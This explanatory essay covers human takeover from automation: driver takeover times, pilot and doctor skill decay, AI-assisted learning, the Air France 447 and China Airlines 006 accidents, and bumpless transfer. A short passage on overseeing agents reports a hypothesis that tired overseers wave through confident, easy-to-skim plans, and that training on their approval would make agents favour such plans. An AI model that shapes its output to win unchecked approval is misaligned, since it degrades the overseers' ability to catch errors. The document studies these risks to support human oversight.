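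Some real drivers would respond faster than the illustration suggests, and others more slowly. Some of the slow 7% would have hurried if they had known they had only 5 seconds. But in some experiments there were drivers who never responded, and the published averages leave them out. Most of the studies also tested the same people in several conditions, and people respond about a second faster the second time. Someone who has to take over once in six months gets no such practice. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't show how much time is safe, because accidents may come from rare extremes, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

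A short takeover time may not mean that the driver took over well. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given 5 seconds of warning responded after 2.10 seconds on average, compared with 2.89 seconds for drivers given 7. But the drivers with less warning also steered and braked more abruptly.

### How long should the warning be?

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time a car should give its driver. They argue against a single fixed figure and propose a formula:

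Time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is extra time that the designer adds to cover errors in the prediction and let the driver take over without rushing. If the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds and the buffer is 6, the car has to request a takeover 9 seconds before it reaches its limit. At 120 km/h, it travels 300 meters in that time. The range of the car's sensors may therefore determine how much time the driver gets, regardless of how much the driver needs.

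The 6-second figure from the review is the average buffer, meaning the time left in the budget after the driver takes over. Studies that recommended a budget suggested between 5 and 15 seconds. For ten of them, Liang and colleagues calculated the buffer by subtracting the takeover time from the recommended budget. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover time 2.65 seconds, and they infer that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

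That inference is weak, because eight of the ten studies recommended the longest buffer they had tested, or a longer one. A study that compares only 4 and 7 seconds has little basis for recommending 12, so the average partly reflects what researchers chose to test. One experiment in the review provides more direct evidence. It compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset limit.

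According to Liang and colleagues, outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, but get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. There is good evidence that too little time is harmful. In a simulator experiment with budgets of 2, 5 and 8 seconds, few drivers with 2 seconds got past the hazard safely, while most of the others did.

There is less evidence of harm from too much time than from too little. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, or become less alert while they wait. In one study, 7 seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. In another, however, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The inverted U is a qualitative summary of such findings, and nobody has measured where its peak lies for a given driver.

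Before asking the driver to take over, a car that adjusts how much time it allows must predict how long the driver will need. Sensors in the steering wheel and pedals are well tested for this purpose, and Liang and colleagues consider cameras that watch the driver's eyes promising. Heart-rate monitors are less reliable because movement disturbs their readings.

Drivers take longer to regain control when they have more time, but the effect levels off. In one experiment, when drivers had 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds to take over, they took an average of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, respectively. Most of the additional time was therefore left over after they had taken over.

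### Simulators and real roads

Only 5 of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis used real cars. Takeover times did not clearly differ between simple and more realistic simulators, which is mildly reassuring. But nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so drivers may feel less need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues expect simulators to show correctly what makes drivers slower or faster, even if the times differ from those in real cars.

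Takeover times have been shorter in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, with averages for individual manufacturers between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. They see this as a sign that simulators and roads can differ substantially. However, these takeovers happened during tests of self-driving cars, where a trained driver watches the road, ready to intervene, so we can infer little from them about how quickly someone reading a newspaper would take over.

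*Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues, 2023) reports a test closer to ordinary use, in which twenty people drove in rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area. The automation was faked, which researchers call the Wizard of Oz method, but drivers could do other things while it was active. They took over faster as they gained experience, as in the simulator studies, and their manual driving afterwards was almost unaffected.

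That last result differs from the 35 to 40 seconds of unsteady steering in Merat and colleagues' simulator, but doesn't refute that finding, because Rydström and colleagues studied congested traffic and Merat and colleagues studied a motorway at 70 mph. Many of the participants on the road also did other things only to some extent, and only after getting used to the system. Most of the evidence on inattentive drivers at motorway speed still comes from simulators.

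### When the driver does not respond

Some drivers will always be too slow to take over, so the car needs a way to manage without them. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, sets rules for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on roads such as motorways and prompt the driver to take over when they reach a limit.

The regulation requires the car to keep driving after a takeover request. If the driver doesn't take over, the car must begin a minimum risk maneuver, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows down in its lane, aiming to brake no harder than 4 meters per second squared, until it stops or the driver takes over.

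When a limit is predictable, such as the end of the motorway, the car has to request a takeover early enough to stop before reaching it. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h but now allows up to 130 km/h. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 meters in 10 seconds and needs another 163 meters to stop when braking at 4 m/s². Unless it slows down earlier, it has to request the takeover more than 500 meters before the limit.

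Ten seconds is enough for nearly all first inputs in the illustration above, and more than the 8 seconds that Samuel and colleagues found drivers need to anticipate hazards. It is too short for the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers, and for people to judge the speeds of surrounding cars as well as they could with more time. The rule allows this because the car slows down under control if the driver responds late. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, though, so the maneuver is a last resort and the driver's response still matters.

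What drivers are allowed to do while the car drives itself affects how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if they might have to take over urgently. According to *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report on the British government's website, some other activities could be allowed as long as the driver can still resume control safely.

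In June 2026 a UN forum went beyond earlier rules on lane keeping and approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists the text as Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses and trucks. A UN official said he expected it to enter into force in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). A fully driverless car may have nobody on board who can take over, so it has to reach a safe stop by itself or get help from a person elsewhere.

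## Do people lose the skills that automation takes over?

A driver who takes back control of a car may steer unsteadily for half a minute without having forgotten how to drive. Skill decay, the loss of a skill through lack of use, takes longer. Bainbridge predicted that automation would cause it, and researchers have since looked for it in pilots and doctors, and more recently in people who work with AI.

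People can also lack a skill because they never acquired it. Suppose two refund supervisors can't correct an overpayment. One issued refunds by hand for years before the agent arrived, and the other has only ever worked with the agent. The first may need only a refresher, while the second has to learn the job. Researchers can show that a skill decayed only if they have evidence that people once had it. Showing that automation kept people from learning requires a comparison group that learned without it.

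### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Cognitive skills fade more than hand skills when people stop practicing. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that the pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. Cognitive skills in flying include recalling procedures, keeping track of the remaining steps, picturing where the aircraft is and recognizing when something is abnormal.

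Airline pilots never stop flying for that long, but automation does much of the work while they fly. Casner and colleagues tested how this affects their skills. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a realistic simulator and took away different parts of the automation.

The pilots still flew fairly well by hand, although only 2 of the 16 said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which control inputs to make) turned off. On the way into the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 15% of cases without either aid, compared with 8% on autopilot. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a study of 16 pilots could easily miss a real one.

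Navigation was much worse. Without the computer that normally follows the route, the pilots had to use radio beacons and a paper chart. All but one could tune the beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so they remembered how to use the equipment. They struggled later, when they had to keep checking the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Four failed to set the final approach course, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made none of the errors that the researchers counted.

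The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and introduced three faults. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong. But when an altimeter gave false readings, only 11 of the 16 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and 8 set it off at least four times.

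Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation does let their skills fade. That is plausible, but they may instead have made more errors because they were less attentive that day.

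The study also cannot prove that the pilots had once navigated better, because nobody had given them the same test years earlier. Forgetting is still the most likely explanation, since all 16 said they had trained extensively with beacons.

Other studies suggest that hand skills are less durable than these results imply. For *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) had pilots fly a challenging flight by hand, and an examiner rated a significant proportion of them as poor. Recent hand-flying predicted their performance better than longer-term hand-flying experience did. Airspeed control was among the skills affected. The link with recent practice may arise partly because pilots who fly well by hand choose to do it more often.

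Airline schedules reduce this problem because they determine how much practice a pilot gets. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains, who had made an average of 3.4 landings in the past month, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had made 16.6. Near the end of a simulated night flight, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilots had to follow the runway's guidance beam by hand. Seven of the captains (25.9%) strayed further from it than licensing standards allow, compared with two of the first officers (6.7%). The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft.

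In a larger study, *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a similar approach. The pilots were divided equally into captains and first officers on long-haul and short-haul routes, which separated the effect of practice from that of rank. The type of route predicted accuracy best, and long-haul pilots flew less accurately. Recent practice was also a significantly stronger predictor than total experience or time since flight school.

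These results conflict with those of Casner and colleagues less than they seem to. Casner's pilots were volunteers, who may be more confident than average, and the researchers counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck's team used the stricter licensing limit. A pilot's control can become less precise and still meet Casner's standard. For someone taking over a refund job, the cognitive results matter more, since the work is almost entirely following procedures, tracking what has been done and spotting what is wrong.

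### Doctors after AI arrived

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the video. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied what happens when doctors who have used such a system work without it. Zhou (2025) reviews their study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

Four Polish centers introduced the AI in late 2021 and then used it for some colonoscopies but not others, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall would reflect a loss of skill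 rather than a failure to learn.

The study has serious weaknesses. It covered only 19 doctors, with too few colonoscopies to analyze each doctor separately. The two groups of patients also differed, and it isn't clear that chance alone decided who went without AI after its introduction. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and that difference would make the fall harder to explain away. But the groups may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If they were busier in the second period and spent less time on each inspection, they could have found fewer adenomas without having lost any skill.

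Critics also cite the secondary outcomes, which only partly support their case. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But adenomas per colonoscopy fell about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is as large in proportion as the fall in the main result and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.071). The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, which hardly changed in number (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

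A longer study from Japan found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and used a running total to track whether doctors' detection was improving or declining. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, while those who started lower didn't change significantly.

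An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered a single hospital, included no beginners, and had developers of the AI system on its team. Half the rooms had no AI, so the doctors presumably still did a lot of work without it. The Japanese result may therefore show that people keep a skill when they use AI only part of the time. Neither that result nor the Polish one can show what happens to people who use AI every time.

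### People who never learn the skill

The evidence is better for people who learn a task with AI's help, because researchers can decide at random who gets that help. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who programmed in Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Everyone had 35 minutes for two programming tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had access to a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. They all then took a quiz without AI.

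Those with AI did worse on the quiz and weren't significantly faster. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without, but the paper puts the difference at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code). People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how to debug. Debugging is also the skill someone most needs when taking over faulty work.

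Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
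| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who used the AI to understand the task scored about as well as those who had no AI. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked for explanations.

The assistant in this trial answered questions in a chat window and did not do the whole job, as an agent would. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents because people don't have to think of what to ask. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this, finding that students understood their own code less well if an agent had edited it than if they had worked with a limited chatbot. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a survey of practitioners, 64.2% named skill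 degradation as a challenge, although the survey did not test whether their skills had declined.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes similar trials in other fields. High school students with access to ChatGPT scored 48% higher in mathematics practice but 17% lower in an exam without it. An AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers also raised practice grades, without harming exam results. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI later did better than a control group on a task without it. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, which suggests that AI helped some of them learn but took the place of learning for others.

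Yao's own study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, over years rather than weeks. It looks for signs of AI use in how they practiced, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs improved slightly more slowly, gaining about 6% less than average. This difference wasn't clear among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Yao had to infer AI use from these signs, but people who solve a problem on the first attempt may just be good at it.

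In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles because programming skill is hard to separate from what people already know. Their 124 participants had to put six objects in order from clues. They began with a few puzzles on their own, then worked for 20 minutes with or without help, and finished with more puzzles on their own. The "AI" was a simulation that revealed the correct position of one random object per request. Each request deducted a small number of points, 0.1 for some participants and 0.18 for others.

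Everyone tended to get faster at placing objects correctly, but people with cheap help improved less. Their rate rose by 1.32 correct objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for people with expensive help and 1.95 for those with none. The evidence for these differences is weak, since the gap between cheap help and no help is significant only at the 10% level in a one-sided test, a more lenient standard than usual. In the final puzzles, people who had received cheap help were as accurate as the rest but took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had received none (p = 0.01).

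The share of their time that people spent working on a puzzle before asking for help predicted how much they improved, though not strongly. How often they asked did not. Each additional minute of independent work, out of 20, went with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% shorter times later. This is a correlation, because people chose how long to try, and more motivated people may both try longer and learn more. Wu and colleagues also found that people's performance with help overestimated how well they would do without it. An employer who judges a supervisor by work done with an agent could likewise overestimate how well the supervisor would do alone.

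### Does overseeing an agent wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer." Overseers need attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the task to judge an agent's actions or step in, but these abilities weaken when they spend the day approving work instead of doing it.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest a possible second mechanism, which they don't measure, that would affect the agents as well. Developers often train and evaluate AI on whether people approve of what it does. A tired overseer may approve a confident, easy-to-skim plan without checking it, and training would count that approval as a success. Later agents would then produce more such plans, which would be even less likely to get a careful check.

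The argument combines lapses in attention with loss of skill, which develop at different speeds. Someone who approves a hundred requests in an afternoon may stop reading them, and a night's sleep could fix that. Losing the ability to do the task takes months, and the studies of pilots are the best evidence for it. None of the studies above tested whether people who had supervised AI agents for months could still do the task without them, so the claim that they lose skill is a prediction from other kinds of automation.

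One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues consider is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts, and its overseer has to keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They also cite people's reports of struggling to concentrate and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The brain study is weak evidence. Margondai and colleagues point out that it had only 54 participants and that a published comment has documented problems with its analysis.

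Some evidence also supports the objectors. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. Yao notes that call-center workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during outages than before they first had it, so they had apparently learned from it. But students with calculators still decide what to calculate, and the call-center workers still answered customers themselves. An agent that does the whole task gives its supervisor less to learn from, which supports Mitchell and colleagues' distinction.

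Better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, don't replace an overseer's judgment, though Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that overseers mainly need better tools. People need judgment to use an explanation, and a wrong explanation can make them trust the agent more. Better tools also don't help an overseer who is exhausted or doesn't know the task. Casner's pilots had working instruments beside the faulty ones, but many didn't check them, even though almost all had noticed the fault.

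The last objection is that AI will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody will need to oversee it. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that current regulations require oversight anyway, and that a system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail them. Even a perfectly aligned agent can also lose its connection to the payment service halfway through 400 refunds, and a person may then have to take over.

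### What preserves a skill?

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 remedies and test none of them, but other research bears on several.

The most direct way to keep a skill is to do the task regularly without AI. The studies of pilots support this indirectly, since recent practice predicted performance better than long experience did. They don't show how much practice is enough. The 1971 experiment suggests that four months without practice is too long for cognitive skills, however well people learned them at first. Manual skills need thorough initial training and then only occasional practice.

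US rules reflect this difference. As Casner and colleagues described them in 2014, pilots could go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but they lost the right to fly on instruments after six months. These limits apply to pilots who don't fly at all, so a pilot who flies every week on autopilot would never reach them. Many airlines also permitted pilots to switch off the automation for practice, but the pilots in the study made limited use of this. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes flew without the autopilot, but only two also turned off the flight director, and none practiced navigating with beacons.

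People may avoid unaided work even when told to do it. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so after stricter instructions. An employer who wants supervisors to issue some refunds by hand each month will probably have to schedule that work.

Simulator training has a mixed record of preserving skills. Boet and colleagues (2011), cited by Casner and colleagues, found that people retained a complex procedural skill for at least a year after a single session in a realistic medical simulator. But in Haslbeck's 2014 study, a quarter of the captains missed the licensing limits, even though all the pilots had four simulator sessions a year. The captains' last two sessions had dealt more with decision-making, while the first officers had practiced flying by hand. In Casner's study, pilots who had practiced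 instrument faults in training handled them no better than those who hadn't. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse the same few failures, which doesn't prepare pilots for others.

Rotation between assisted and unassisted work is largely untested. Haslbeck and Hoermann recommend that long-haul pilots also fly short routes, but they didn't test this. The Japanese hospital came closest to a test by keeping AI out of half its rooms. It saw no decline, but it had no comparison group of doctors who used AI all the time.

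Mitchell and colleagues also propose making AI slightly less convenient, for example by having people record their own view before they see the AI's answer, or by showing the answer only when they ask for it. Experiments support parts of this proposal. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people ask for assistance reduced their over-reliance on AI. In their own experiment, people who had paid more for each hint solved the final puzzles faster than those who had paid less (87 seconds versus 112, p < 0.01). Results from the mathematics tutor that gave hints instead of answers are also consistent with the proposal. But people in all of these tests were solving problems themselves, and a supervisor who has handed over the whole job may never make the first attempt that such designs try to protect.

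Two of the remedies are new and untested. One tracks whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other checks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires. An older idea is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them. This wouldn't preserve any skill by itself, but it would show when someone needs practice. For example, a manager could slip a wrong amount into a list of refunds awaiting approval and find out within a day whether the supervisor still notices.

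## What went wrong when pilots suddenly had to fly by hand?

Unlike pilots in a simulator study, airline crews in the middle of a long flight usually don't expect something to fail. In two accidents, such crews lost control soon after taking over from the autopilot, and flight recorders captured both takeovers almost second by second. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic while the aircraft was flying normally. In 1985, the autopilot of China Airlines flight 006 kept flying for minutes after an engine lost power, and by the time the captain took over, the aircraft was rolling onto its side.

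### Air France 447: a sudden handover without a reason

The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigator, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in charge. At 2:10:05 UTC, at 35,000 feet, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls.

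The aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right within two seconds. The flying pilot tried to correct the roll with large movements of the stick and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. About 5 seconds after the disconnection, a stall warning sounded briefly. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

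After 11 seconds, the other copilot correctly said they had lost the speed readings. He noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend, and the flying pilot lowered the nose somewhat. By 44 seconds the nose was only about 6 degrees up, and one of the speed displays was working again. Two seconds later the stall warning began to sound continuously. The flying pilot applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall.

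When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was descending at 10,000 feet per minute. The copilots told him they had lost control and had tried everything. He hadn't seen how it happened and had no time to question them. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

The aircraft's computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, and a check designed to detect several blocked probes had triggered. But the crew saw only the consequences. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the controls switched to "alternate law", a mode that lacked the usual protection against stalling. No message identified the speed measurements as the cause. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the crew to think the danger was flying too fast.

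The crew therefore had to infer the fault from a changing list of messages and choose the procedure for unreliable airspeed themselves, but they never called for it. Casner's pilots had a similar difficulty in the simulator, where they noticed faults much more reliably than they dealt with them.

Other signals made the stall harder to recognize. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The flight director's bars, which had disappeared, came back 4 seconds before that warning and indicated a climb. Later, whenever the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, the system rejected the readings of the wings' angle to the air, and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose made the readings valid and set the warning off again. At least twice, the flying pilot reacted by pulling the nose back up, which silenced the warning. BEA thought it was probably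 too late to recover by then.

BEA's explanation includes surprise, missing information and a lack of training, though it doesn't apportion blame. BEA thought any crew would naturally be surprised in the first few seconds, and that this could explain the pilot's abrupt first movements. It found it harder to explain why he kept pulling back. He may have been acting on his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, or concentrating on the roll, but BEA did not settle on one reason.

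The copilots seem more likely to have never learned the necessary skills than to have lost them. Neither had trained at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Both had rehearsed losing airspeed readings in a simulator a few months earlier, but without the burst of messages they received on the real flight. Air France's manual explained the physics of high-altitude flight in 38 pages, but Bainbridge had warned that people don't retain this kind of teaching without practice.

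None of these factors was enough on its own to cause the crash. Earlier crews had also lost their airspeed readings in cruise, doubted the stall warning and failed to carry out the emergency maneuver, yet they had not strayed far from their flight paths. BEA concluded that the plan for such failures depended on the crew first steadying the aircraft and then diagnosing the problem. On flight 447, the crew did not steady the aircraft, which also kept them from diagnosing the problem.

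### China Airlines 006: a handover that came too late

On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747 carrying 274 people from Taipei to Los Angeles was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes how, at about 10:11:10 Pacific time, the outermost engine on the right failed to speed up with the other three. A minute and a half later, it stopped producing power.

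With more thrust on the left, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. Pilots are trained to counter this mainly with the rudder. The autopilot couldn't use the rudder, so it held the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
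| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 23° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left, captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

For more than a minute, the bank hardly changed while the autopilot used up its remaining control. Once it had none left, the aircraft rolled to the right, slowly at first and then faster.

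The captain was watching the engine and the airspeed. The aircraft was 4,000 feet above its long-range cruising altitude for three engines, and the autopilot held it there as the speed fell. The aircraft also slipped sideways because the correction didn't use the rudder, which added drag and slowed it further. At about 10:14:30 the captain switched to a simpler autopilot mode and used it to lower the nose. The speed kept falling, so 20 seconds later he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster by hand.

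In the next 33 seconds, the aircraft fell more than 10,000 feet and rolled over, and its nose dropped as far as 68 degrees below the horizon. It entered cloud, and the captain and first officer believed their attitude indicators, which show how the aircraft is tilted, had failed. The NTSB concluded that the indicators had worked and the pilots were disoriented. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after coming out of the cloud and seeing the horizon. He landed in San Francisco with parts of the tail missing and two people seriously injured.

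The captain knew about the engine and the falling speed, but he had to infer that the autopilot was nearing the limit of its control over the plane, because no alert warned him. The only early sign was the position of the control wheel, which he wasn't holding and didn't normally check. But for the 52 seconds before he disconnected the autopilot, the attitude indicator, next to the airspeed indicator he was watching, showed a growing bank to the right. Missing information therefore explains the first part of this accident better than the last part.

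The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments as the probable cause, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It argued that flying by hand would probably have made him more alert to the uneven thrust, because he would have had to correct for it himself. It also noted that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, but he had to switch when the aircraft already needed an immediate and correct response.

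The NTSB didn't list lost skill or surprise as a cause, although it found that the captain was confused when he took over. He had handled engine failures on 11 simulator flights during his initial 747 training. However, the airline's simulator program didn't include recovery from unusual attitudes such as a steep, banked dive, and neither did those of the major US airlines.

It also considered fatigue, since the accident happened at 2:14 a.m. Taipei time, hours after the captain's usual bedtime. It decided against fatigue because he had rested during the flight and seemed alert to the situation. That reasoning isn't entirely convincing, because a tired pilot might also fix his attention on one instrument. The engine failure can't explain the accident by itself, since the same engine had lost power on two earlier flights and both had continued safely.

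### How a correction hides a fault

On flight 006, the autopilot masked a growing problem by correcting for it, as Bainbridge had warned automation could. A simple model shows why the person then takes over when the task is in its worst state. Suppose a fault pushes the system off course with strength *d*, and the controller can push back with strength up to *c*. While *d* is smaller than *c*, the two cancel out and the system appears normal. Once *d* exceeds *c*, only the difference, *d* − *c*, is visible.

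If the controller can counter a push of up to 20 and the fault's push has grown to 23, the person sees the effect of only the remaining 3. If they take over and the correction stops, they face the full 23. They also haven't practiced holding back 5 or 10, as they would have if they had been in control while the fault grew.

Something like this happened on flight 006. Within 3 to 4 seconds of the captain disconnecting the autopilot, the control wheel had returned to the center, removing the leftward correction. The recorder then shows the wheel turned as much as 59 degrees to the right, which would have worsened the roll. The NTSB concluded that the captain's actions had probably aggravated the situation.

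Bainbridge suggested that automation should also monitor the variables it controls for unusual movement. On flight 006, an alarm set to half the autopilot's limit would have gone off by 10:13:10, at least 100 seconds before the captain took over. He might have ignored it, but the wings were still almost level then, and he would have had time to use the rudder.

On Flight 447, by contrast, the autopilot disconnected at once with a loud warning instead of masking a growing fault. This satisfies Bainbridge's rule that automatic systems should fail obviously. The crew knew that the autopilot had stopped but not why, so a design can follow that rule and still leave people without the information they need.

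### Switching control without a jump

Control engineers use a standard method called bumpless transfer to prevent a sudden change when a person and a machine exchange control. Brian Hrankowsky, an engineer whose question the International Society of Automation (ISA) published, says that in his plants the term usually means the controller's output stays where it was when the operator switches to manual. When the operator switches back to automatic, the controller starts from the current output and its target is set to the current measurement, so the output doesn't change until the target or the measurement does.

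A common type of controller calculates its output *u*, such as how far to open a valve, as

*u* = *K*·*e* + *I*

Here *e* is the error (the target minus the measured value), and the gain *K* sets how strongly the controller reacts to it. *I* is the accumulated correction, which builds up while an error persists, so it comes to reflect any lasting disturbance, such as cold weather that makes a heater work harder.

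Suppose *K* is 2, the error is 0.5 and the accumulated correction is 5. The output is then 2 × 0.5 + 5 = 6. An operator who takes over has to start at 6, because starting the manual control at 0 would drop the output by 6 at once. Only 1 of those 6 units came from the error shown on the display, and the other 5 had built up earlier.

The same problem arises in the other direction. If the operator's manual output is *m*, the controller has to begin with

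*I* = *m* − *K*·*e*

With *m* at 6 and the error still 0.5, *I* = 6 − 1 = 5, and the controller's first output is 6, the same as the operator's. If *I* started at 0 instead, the first output would be 1, a drop of 5. If the operator had meanwhile raised the output to 8, *I* would have to be 7.

Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes how industrial controllers do this calculation automatically. In the course notebook *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer*, the controller keeps running while a person is in charge and recalculates *I* at every step, so it is always ready to take over. Another set of course notes, *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer*, recommends giving the controller a measurement of the valve's actual position. A valve can stick or someone can move it by hand, so a controller that relies only on its own commands could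 start from the wrong value.

The 747 training manual told pilots to respond to an engine failure by trimming the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centered, and only then to disengage the autopilot. It also recommended holding the controls firmly during the switch. Trimming first moves the correction from the wheel, where it is lost when the autopilot disengages, to the rudder, where it stays. The captain of flight 006 didn't trim the rudder before disengaging the autopilot.

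A smooth transfer keeps the output the same, but it can't ensure that the output is right. Shortly before the autopilot disconnected on flight 447, the automatic thrust control had reduced power to slow the aircraft slightly. When the autopilot disconnected, thrust stayed at that setting for several seconds. The engines' fan speed was 84%, but level flight needed 95%. Thrust didn't jump, but the pilots took over in the middle of an adjustment. The notebook on bumpless transfer adds the condition that the system should be at or near a steady state when control changes hands, and flight 006 was far from meeting it.

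### What an agent has been compensating for

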